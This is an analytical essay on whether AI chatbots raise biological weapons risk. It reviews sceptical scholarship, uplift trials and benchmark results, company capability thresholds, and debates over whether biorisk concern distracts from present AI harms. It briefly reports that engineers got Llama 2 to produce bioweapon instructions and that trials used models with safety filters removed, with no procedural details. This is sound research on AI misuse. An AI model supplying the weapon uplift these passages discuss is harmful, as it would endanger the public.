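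The reviewers cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. One source for the figure is US Senate testimony by Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who devised the classroom exercise and a leading figure in the misuse camp. The title of his testimony compares pandemic agents to nuclear weapons. The reviewers treat 30,000 as a small number that shows how high the barriers are, but someone who thinks each of those people could start a pandemic would find it frighteningly large and ask whether AI will add to it.

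### Biological tools

Peppin and colleagues found no experiments that compared attackers with and without biological tools, so they looked at how well the tools perform in ordinary science. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has transformed parts of biology, but researchers who used its predictions to search for drugs got worse results than with structures measured in a laboratory. The predictions rely on patterns learned from data and very little on physics or chemistry, so they cannot account for conditions such as temperature.

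The reviewers reasoned that tools that struggle with legitimate drug design are unlikely to be reliable for designing weapons. They added that the tools need skilled users, and that progress may be slow and uneven because biological data is expensive to produce and often belongs to companies. They knew of no case of anyone using a biological tool to cause real harm.

This part of the argument is reasonable but indirect, because poor performance at one demanding task only suggests poor performance at another. The reviewers also find it reassuring that the danger is mostly confined to governments and sophisticated users. But skilled users were always the main concern with biological tools, and one of them could do just as much damage however few there are.

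The reviewers were similarly doubtful about compute thresholds, like the one in President Biden's order, because small models can match larger ones and biological tools need relatively little computation. A developer could also avoid a special limit for biological models by changing the share of biological data used in training.

### What the reviewers recommended

Peppin and colleagues recommended that researchers study the whole biorisk chain, with help from experts in biology and risk management, rather than test only the information an AI model can provide. They also recommended concentrating on models built or adapted for biology instead of assuming every general-purpose model is a risk. They said policy should aim for more precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm, and for realistic experiments with proper comparison groups.

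People in the misuse camp could support most of this, since better experiments would strengthen their case if they are right. The advice to shift attention away from general-purpose models is more contentious, and it looks weaker since 2026, when *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported that such models gave beginners substantial help with computer-based biology problems.

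The review's final version discusses two systems that appeared after the December draft, OpenAI's deep research and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI had reported that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beginning to match or exceed human performance on several biology tests, but warned that test scores might not translate into real-world ability. The final version includes both statements, and its conclusion is the same as the draft's.

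They also qualified that conclusion, describing biological harm from AI as a future risk rather than an immediate threat and calling for repeated assessment as new systems arrive. They wrote that anyone who read the paper as a dismissal of the danger had misunderstood it, because "such dismissal would be irresponsible". Their dispute is about evidence, in the sense used earlier. They named the kind of experiment that could change their minds, which suggests they don't consider the risk absurd.

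### The argument from past weapons programmes

Much of the review's scepticism comes from scholars of biological weapons. Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris published a critique of "myths" about synthetic biology in 2014, almost a decade before the current debate, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has written about the role of expertise in past weapons programmes. Peppin and colleagues cite the 2014 article and take their definition of biorisk from later work by Lentzos. These scholars study weapons, disarmament and the practice of science rather than AI ethics, and their reasons for doubting that bioweapons are easy to make do not depend on chatbots.

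Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to AI in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that the US State Department sponsored. They began with headlines suggesting that chatbots would let anyone build sophisticated weapons. They argued that such claims are wrong about what makes these weapons hard to build. Biological weapons depend on living things, which evolve and react to how people handle them, so their behavior is harder to predict than the physical properties of nuclear materials. Developers therefore face a long period of trial and error, and the skill they gain from it is harder to obtain than the materials.

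History gives this argument some support. Lentzos and colleagues reason that if bioweapons were simple to make, more governments and terrorist groups would have succeeded. Attacks by violent groups have been rare and crude. They also cite a 2023 assessment in which British intelligence experts rated AI as no better than "an extremely junior analyst". That assessment is now dated. The evidence from past weapons programmes has held up better, but those programmes took place before anyone could consult an AI system when an experiment failed.

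Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that this may have created a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical work to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skills that experts might have expected him to lack. It is less persuasive about biology, since chemicals do not evolve, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

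Much depends on how much of the skill someone can put into words, as in Sandbrink's discussion of tacit knowledge. Settling this requires comparing people doing practical laboratory work with and without AI. Studies of chatbot users at their desks and the historians' cases cannot settle it.

Lentzos and colleagues use the word "hype", but they place themselves between hype and dismissal. They expect AI to be somewhat useful to violent people looking for information, and they want governments or an international scientific body to assess the risk in a more structured way. One of their worries is that excitement about AI will make the disarmament community overlook other dangers.

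### Criticism of AI hype in general

Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru are among the best-known critics of inflated claims about AI, but that doesn't mean they dismiss the bioweapons warning. A person's opinion about human extinction from AI is a poor guide to their opinion about bioweapons. A chatbot could help a terrorist without being conscious, having goals or understanding biology as a scientist does, as long as it gave correct answers often enough to be worth consulting.

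Someone who thinks chatbots are unreliable also has a reason to doubt both fears. An attacker without training would struggle to tell a good answer from a confidently stated mistake. Whether that doubt is justified depends on how often a particular model is wrong about biology, which no one can work out from general arguments about language models.

Kapoor and colleagues made the same distinction in their paper on open models. They included biosecurity among seven misuse risks and examined it alongside scams and disinformation. They mentioned an AI takeover only in a footnote, where they called such scenarios speculative and set them aside.

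## Has later evidence supported the sceptical review?

Peppin and colleagues were judging the models of 2024 when they described biological harm from AI as a future risk rather than an immediate threat. People in the misuse camp can reply that newer models made that judgement out of date within months of the December 2024 draft. In May 2025, before the final version came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against being used to make weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July, and by then some models were outscoring virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialities.

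This reply is partly right. It is strongest on what models know and weakest on what people can do with them in a laboratory.

### Precautions in 2025

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections for a model once it reaches a stated level of capability, or if the company cannot yet show that the model is far enough below that level. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, but it applied them, partly to gain practice before they became essential. It said it might remove them if further testing put the model below the threshold.

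OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* rated the product "High" for biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do so. It repeated the rating and the caveat for GPT-5. Fortune (2025) nevertheless presented the rating as a finding that ChatGPT agent could give novices meaningful help.

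Peppin and colleagues had asked whether the evidence showed that AI added to the danger, while the companies asked whether the evidence ruled that out. Thin evidence can fail to do either, so a High rating does not contradict the review.

The ratings do show that the companies had lost a source of reassurance. One of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial explains the change in an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Companies could once point to biology tests on which their models did worse than experts, but after the models overtook the experts, those tests could no longer rule out danger.

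The ratings are also self-reported. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what to publish. It has a reason to understate the risk, since safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate scientists, but also a reason to overstate it, since calling a product dangerously capable advertises its capability.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), addressed to sceptics, describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to the plans written with Claude 4 models and found fewer critical failures in them. The reviewers had examined the same kind of experiment, but this result was clearly different, and Anthropic presented it as an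 update to the earlier research. However, the trials tested only planning, and Anthropic, which ran them, also sells the model.

Anthropic had also run a laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people did fairly basic work. Those with Claude did no better than those without, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought, though the trial was too small and the work too basic to support a stronger conclusion.

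### What models know about virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025, covers why laboratory experiments have gone wrong and how to fix them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the test has 322 questions, and that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. The latest models scored between 55% and 61%. OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own fields, according to METR.

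The test matters to the argument about tacit knowledge because people normally learn troubleshooting by working in a laboratory. If a model can answer such questions, someone must have put at least part of that skill into words. Many answers consist of several correct statements, and a test-taker who misses one gets the question wrong, so the experts' average of 22% doesn't mean that virologists fail at four-fifths of what they try.

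The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Beam's developers used the test on their model, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

Novices who took the test with a chatbot's help scored 28%, about half of what the latest models scored alone. Some of the gap may be because those novices used older models. But a person with a chatbot also has to ask a useful question and recognise a good answer.

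The figure of 28% comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which covered several computer-based tests. Across all of them, chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper reports that novices were 4.16 times more accurate, but that number appears to compare odds rather than percentages. The gain is large either way. On one test, which required long written answers about virology, novices with chatbots did no better than those without.

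Later models can also put some of their knowledge to practical use. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded experts on tasks that combined biology and programming, and one wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. Peppin and colleagues knew of no public experiments testing whether someone could use AI-written code to misdirect an automated laboratory. The robot did ordinary scientific work, so the result shows that part of the scenario is technically possible, but not that anyone could misuse the robot.

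### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial so far of the kind the reviewers had called for, in which novices did real laboratory work. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus chatbots. The second group could choose among leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

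The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants came to a real laboratory for four hours a day and worked alone on five tasks modelled on producing a virus. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to choose the right materials from an inventory. The people who marked the results did not know who had used a chatbot. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed a core sequence of three tasks.

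Four people in the chatbot group completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Most other measures, however, slightly favoured the chatbot group. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. In one task, the rates were 68.8% and 55.3%. Among people who had attended almost every session, the gap in that task was wider (79.7% and 62.5%) and statistically significant. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the chatbot group was ahead at 21 of them.

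Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a person with a chatbot would succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as a person without one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes anything from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. The estimated probability that chatbots helped at all was 85.5%. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

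They had also expected far more people to succeed, with completion rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. A trial of 150 participants would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Why both sides can cite the trial

Sceptics can point to a trial in which people with the best chatbots of the time, no safety filters and eight weeks to practise finished no more often than people with a search engine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people in the chatbot group became somewhat less confident in chatbots, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. METR reports that the result surprised most specialists and experienced forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates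 of the risk somewhat.

The trial is evidence against a large effect from the chatbots of 2025, but people worried about misuse can answer that it was too small to rule out a worrying effect, and that the chatbot group got further through the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend. The internet group's performance is also a problem for sceptics, because it weakens the idea that beginners can't learn this work by themselves. Five complete beginners finished the core tasks with no teacher and no AI, and far more people than expected managed one task that the researchers had thought would depend on tacit knowledge.

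The conditions differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work, and never asking anyone to join the tasks into a single project. But participants could not study at home or ask a friend for help, and four in ten of the chatbot users never uploaded a picture. A real attacker might be more persistent or recruit someone with training. In its essay, METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

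The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the study, and Anthropic co-sponsored it. The funders commented on the design but did not control it, and the registered plan and blind marking left little opportunity to influence the result.

### Newer models

The participants used models available between June and August 2025, which are now well behind the best ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. METR's essay puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million. It suggests running a trial every six months, but four new leading models came out while the 2025 one was under way.

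The closest substitute is a second analysis of the 2025 data. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. It concentrates on one task that began with choosing materials, a decision people could make entirely on a computer.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (about 21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials, both right and wrong. Judging by the notebooks, only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. If the success rate at the practical stage should be calculated from those 29, it was as high as 41%.

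So some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill began with bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and they think a new trial could find a larger effect. The prediction is reasonable, but they tested the quality of the advice, not whether beginners with better advice would succeed in the laboratory. SecureBio has a stake in the argument because it built the Virology Capabilities Test and has published an essay calling the tacit knowledge barrier a myth.

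Anthropic's classifications have moved further than the laboratory evidence. The company now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, explains that a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1 too.

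By saying "treats", the company can apply safeguards without claiming to have proved that a model is dangerous. Anthropic judged that another 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 5, would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and said this judgement was uncertain.

The higher threshold, CB-2, is harder to interpret because Anthropic changed its wording in 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the older text was about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the newer text, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears to set a more demanding test. A statement that a model has not reached CB-2 therefore offers limited reassurance, since the model could still be of real use to a capable team.

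Outsiders can only partly check these judgements. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and pointed out how much the decision depended on labour-intensive tests with people.

### Three claims inside the word "hype"

People who describe the bioweapons warning as hype may mean that the studies behind it were weak, that the models of the time added little danger, or that there was never a good reason to worry. Later evidence supports some of these claims much more than others.

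Later evidence supports the review's criticism of the studies. Hong and colleagues make much the same criticism of earlier laboratory research, which they describe as rare and usually either very short or limited to ten people or fewer. Their own trial had far more participants and a much larger budget, but it still could not establish whether chatbots help moderately or not at all. However, this weakness affects reassuring studies as much as alarming ones.

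The claim that the models of 2024 added little is probably right for practical laboratory work by beginners. If the stronger models of mid-2025 produced at most a modest average gain in that work, the older models are unlikely to have produced a large one. The claim is less certain for planning, because the early studies could have missed a moderate effect and Anthropic found a clear one by 2025. The review's assessment of biological tools also has some later support. Sundaram describes a March 2025 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found that current tools could help design toxins and other molecules but could not design a new virus. The report also found that the tools did not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical product.

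Later evidence does not support the claim that the concern was unfounded, which Peppin and colleagues never made. Within two years of their draft, models that had trailed virologists on difficult practical questions were beating them, and beginners with chatbots were far better at computer-based biology than those without. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the newer research, finds that the help may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Citing the FAccT review today as an account of current models goes against the warning of Peppin and colleagues, who wanted a fresh assessment of each new generation.

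But better laboratory results would not raise the danger by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that chatbots made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of the things needed to cause an outbreak.

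It is unclear whether the review's thirteen authors would still call the risk a future one. Kapoor signed a 2026 letter about biological safeguards, but he could support safeguards without changing his view of what the 2024 studies showed.

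## Has concern about bioweapons drawn attention from present harms?

The argument that concern about bioweapons distracts from present harms is partly a moral judgement about whose suffering should come first, which no experiment can settle. It also rests on the factual claim that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to another, which researchers can check. But most of the people who made that claim were writing about human extinction, not biological weapons.

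### Who made the claim, and about what

The example most directly about bioweapons is from 13 September 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine private "AI Insight Forums". Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology told the senators that engineers had got Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to produce instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris said the model gave more detail than YouTube did.

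Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies how to audit AI systems, was also at the forum. She had already complained that summer that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start working on. In an essay for *The Atlantic* after the forum, she argued that AI's present matters more than its imagined future.

Accounts from people who were in the room only partly support this. One senator remembered the exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg as one of the few moments that caught people's attention, because nearly everyone else had said the same thing. But the warning took up little of the senators' time, because nobody pressed Harris for details and the meeting went straight on to the next speaker.

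Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made the best-known version of the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and faked pornography as the real dangers of AI, and accused company laboratories of using poor research to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They criticized a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The article does not mention biological weapons. Bender and Hanna come closest to the subject when they mock the voluntary promises that AI companies made to the White House in the summer of 2023 for hinting at an apocalypse. Those promises included testing for biosecurity risks, a narrower subject than the end of humanity.

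The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors took a milder position, wanting people to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns. Even so, *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) argued that existential risk makes such good headlines that it diverts attention from immediate threats. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker gave examples of what she thought people were missing, including biased decisions about loans and parole, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the exploitation of workers in poorer countries. A short companion piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), recommended starting an ethical critique of AI with the power of the large technology companies.

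Jecker works in medical ethics, so she falls outside the definition of an AI ethics researcher used here. Her argument is also hard to use against biosecurity, because it implies that talk of an AI apocalypse might draw attention away from preventing pandemics too. She named emerging infectious diseases as one of the grave dangers that deserve a balanced assessment, and her paper lists drug-resistant microbes among the threats that such talk can obscure.

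Other well-known versions of the claim also concern extinction. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* was a scholarly reply to it. Later that year, Myers West and Kak, the leaders of the AI Now Institute, made a similar argument to the editorial's in *The Atlantic*. They wrote in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* that the risks of new technologies are real and are not science fiction. The institute's separate argument about weapons concerns military surveillance.

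### Does the argument carry over to bioweapons?

Some reasons for resenting talk of extinction do not apply to bioweapons. Jecker and her co-authors object to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, because it can justify neglecting people alive today. A biological attack would kill people alive today, and a severe pandemic would probably be worst for people who have poor healthcare and cannot work from home. Anyone who cares about marginalised people therefore has a reason to want to prevent such an attack. Whether that justifies much spending depends on how likely an attack is, which is a dispute about evidence.

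Critics also suspect technology leaders of promoting fears of extinction to make their products look powerful and themselves look indispensable. The forum does not fit that pattern well, because the head of one of the largest AI companies, which had an open-weight model to defend, played down the bioweapons warning. Other companies have stressed the risk, so commercial interest can favor either response.

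The argument about scarce resources applies here too. An official who spends a morning on synthetic DNA can't spend the same morning on hiring software. But people can also make more time for AI by spending less on unrelated subjects, and a warning about one danger may make them more alert to others.

Researchers can check for a shift in attention in three places. The public might worry less about present harms after hearing about catastrophes. Lawmakers and the foundations that fund research and advice might change what they spend time and money on. Public bodies might drop fairness from their work when they take on biological risk.

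### What extinction stories do to public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

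Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

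If the distraction claim were true of the public, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of predictions they tested.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
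|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven effects on immediate harm that Hoes and Gilardi discuss were positive. The table leaves out one of these six, a rise of 0.14 on a ten-point scale, which comes from a second version of the capability question in the third study. Throughout, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

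The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only result that supports the distraction claim. Its p-value after the correction was 0.051, too close to the usual limit of 0.05 to dismiss the result on that basis alone. A stronger reason to doubt it is that the larger third study did not replicate it. Judging by that study's figures, the true effect was unlikely to be a fall of more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale. But the third study had no British participants, so it did not test whether the earlier result was specific to them.

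A more basic limitation of the design is that participants could rate every kind of harm highly. They did not have to choose among harms, whereas a newspaper editor with one front page or a minister with one bill to introduce does. The experiments also measured people's reactions to a handful of headlines, so they could not show what effect years of coverage might have.

Hoes described the result cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay by a writer worried about existential risk, goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence against one version of that claim, namely that ordinary people who hear about extinction stop caring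 about bias and lost jobs.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study of how to get the public involved in governing AI. They concluded that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and argue that concern rises when messages are about things closer to people's own lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If warnings about extinction hold so little public attention, they are unlikely to draw much of it away from present harms.

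Warnings about bioweapons may draw more attention from present harms than warnings about extinction do, because most adults have lived through a pandemic and a terrorist with a chatbot is easier to picture than a machine that escapes human control. Or they could make people more suspicious of AI companies in general, and so raise concern about present harms too. Nobody appears to have tested this. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment used extinction stories, and its participants were members of the public, whereas Raji's complaint was about what senators heard.

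### What senators spent their time on

Only one of the ten topics Schumer planned for his forums was about "doomsday scenarios", which gives a rough idea of how much of the agenda catastrophic risk took up. The others included the workforce, copyright, privacy and liability, and AI's role in social life. Tech Policy Press followed the series, and *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who attended and what they discussed.

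The doomsday forum, the eighth, took place on 6 December 2023. Schumer opened it by asking the 17 participants to estimate, in thirty seconds or less, the chance that advanced AI would end in disaster. Miller's summary listed ten issues, including "nuclear and bioweapons", deepfakes, and the balance between short-term and long-term risks. The participants included Janet Haven, the head of Data and Society, and Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, the contractor that had worked on three of the four early uplift studies. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), Casagrande told Schumer that the firm had been working with AI developers since February to reduce the risk of biological misuse.

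Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur who attended, put bioweapons first in his public letter about the day, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*. But present harms came up too. Okezue Bell, who leads a technology advocacy group called Fidutam, told Miller that many participants thought tackling near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones. Schumer (2023) ended the session by naming both immediate and long-term risks in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*.

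The ninth forum, held the same day on national security, is a better example of civil rights losing out. Most of the 21 participants came from the technology and defence industries or had held senior military and government posts. Miller counted two civil society groups and one trade union. Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese government eight times in about 450 words of opening remarks. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that Congress was exempting security agencies from the safeguards it wanted for everyone else, but the discussion focused on funding and how quickly the armed forces could adopt AI. Competition with China seems to have received more attention than fear of a chatbot-assisted attack.

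The Senate also held public hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) analysed six that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. She found that witnesses and senators kept repeating three beliefs about AI: that it would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values.

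Leach agrees with Bender and Hanna that the hearings neglected present harms, but her evidence suggests a different cause. Senators set those harms aside because they expected AI to cure cancer and help with climate change, even though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told them its systems could not yet do such things. The same optimism weakened the case for acting on catastrophic risks. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, thought AI with superhuman abilities might be only a couple of years away, yet he did not expect anyone to pause its development. On Leach's account, the promise of future benefits outweighed concerns about both discrimination and catastrophe.

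Leach's study is limited evidence on this question because she was looking for beliefs about technological progress and did not count how often speakers mentioned each kind of harm. Bioweapons did come up, notably when Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified at the second hearing. Their absence from her three themes shows that they were not part of the pattern she was looking for, but not how much time they took up. Two of the six hearings were devoted to present concerns, one to journalism and one to election deepfakes.

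Leach's appendix lists 21 witnesses and is dominated by people from industry. She classifies only one witness as an AI ethics researcher: Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at Hugging Face who previously worked at Google. The shortage of AI ethics researchers among the witnesses could explain much of the neglect, whatever the other witnesses were worried about.

Mitchell testified in September 2024 alongside William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI over its approach to safety. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), Saunders warned that future systems might help create new biological weapons, and said OpenAI's latest model could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Mitchell's opening statement was about how companies collect data and document their models, and whether they consider foreseeable harms before building anything. She didn't mention bioweapons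 or criticize others for doing so.

Saunders's warning did not dominate the hearing. Blumenthal had opened it with foreign interference in elections, sexual images of schoolchildren made with AI, and cloned voices used to defraud older people. After the opening statements, senators asked about OpenAI's internal safety procedures, pay for journalists whose work trains AI models, and faked videos of candidates. When one asked about an agreement that let a new government body, the US AI Safety Institute, test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both Mitchell and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, approved of it. Mitchell favored it because independent tests would hold companies to their claims about how well their products worked. Such testing is as useful for detecting bias as for detecting dangerous knowledge of biology.

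Individual politicians have also pursued both concerns. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in 2023 to have the government assess how AI could contribute to biological threats, and another in 2024 to protect people from discriminatory algorithms. Neither had enough votes to become law in that Congress, and a senator does not gain votes for one such bill by dropping the other.

### Who pays for the advice

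Concern about bioweapons could still have influenced lawmakers indirectly, through the people who advise them. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing specialists in AI and biosecurity in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Politico* later reported that Open Philanthropy had also given RAND, which ran one of the early uplift experiments, more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

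James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Ireland, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that ideas about dangerous future AI spread through government because the wealthy effective altruism movement promoted them, rather than because experts agreed that they were urgent. Effective altruism tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. O'Sullivan attributes the spread of these ideas to money from Open Philanthropy, which had close ties to the movement. He also writes that the movement encouraged its members to take public jobs, and that some members of the British taskforce on advanced AI had documented links to it.

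The reporting is good evidence that biosecurity specialists gained access to congressional offices, but weaker evidence that they displaced work on discrimination. An office that gets a free specialist in biosecurity will probably hear more about biosecurity, and no comparable programme seems to have supplied specialists in algorithmic discrimination on the same scale. Showing displacement would require examples of offices that dropped work on discrimination after such an adviser arrived. Other funders with different interests were also paying for advice, including large technology companies that supported a separate group of congressional fellows.

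Grants to AI ethics organisations did not shrink in 2023, when talk of catastrophe was at its height. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the League another $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI.

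These figures make it hard to believe that these organisations simply lost funding, at least in the first year. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the public mood changed. The rise in grants also does not show what the organisations would have received without the competition. Warnings about extinction may even have helped them, by making every large foundation feel it should support work on AI.

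### The British institute drops bias

O'Sullivan makes the same complaint about public bodies, arguing that political attention in Britain, the United States and the European Union goes to speculative future systems while the laws that protect workers and limit surveillance fall behind. He was writing about superintelligence, but biological risk is often the most concrete item on those institutions' agendas. In 2025 all three governments changed how they dealt with AI risks, and each continued to address biological risk while giving fairness less priority.

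Britain had separated the two kinds of harm from the start. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered misuse, sudden advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered effects on society, including fairness and human rights. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias and discrimination, but thought existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with them. The new AI Safety Institute still planned to study effects on society, including biased outputs, alongside its testing for biological and chemical risks.

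In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

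Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that the UK government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. The government had previously promised to tackle a wide range of harms through that body, and he could not see who would deal with them now. The Ada Lovelace Institute could object to the removal of bias without thinking the work on weapons unnecessary.

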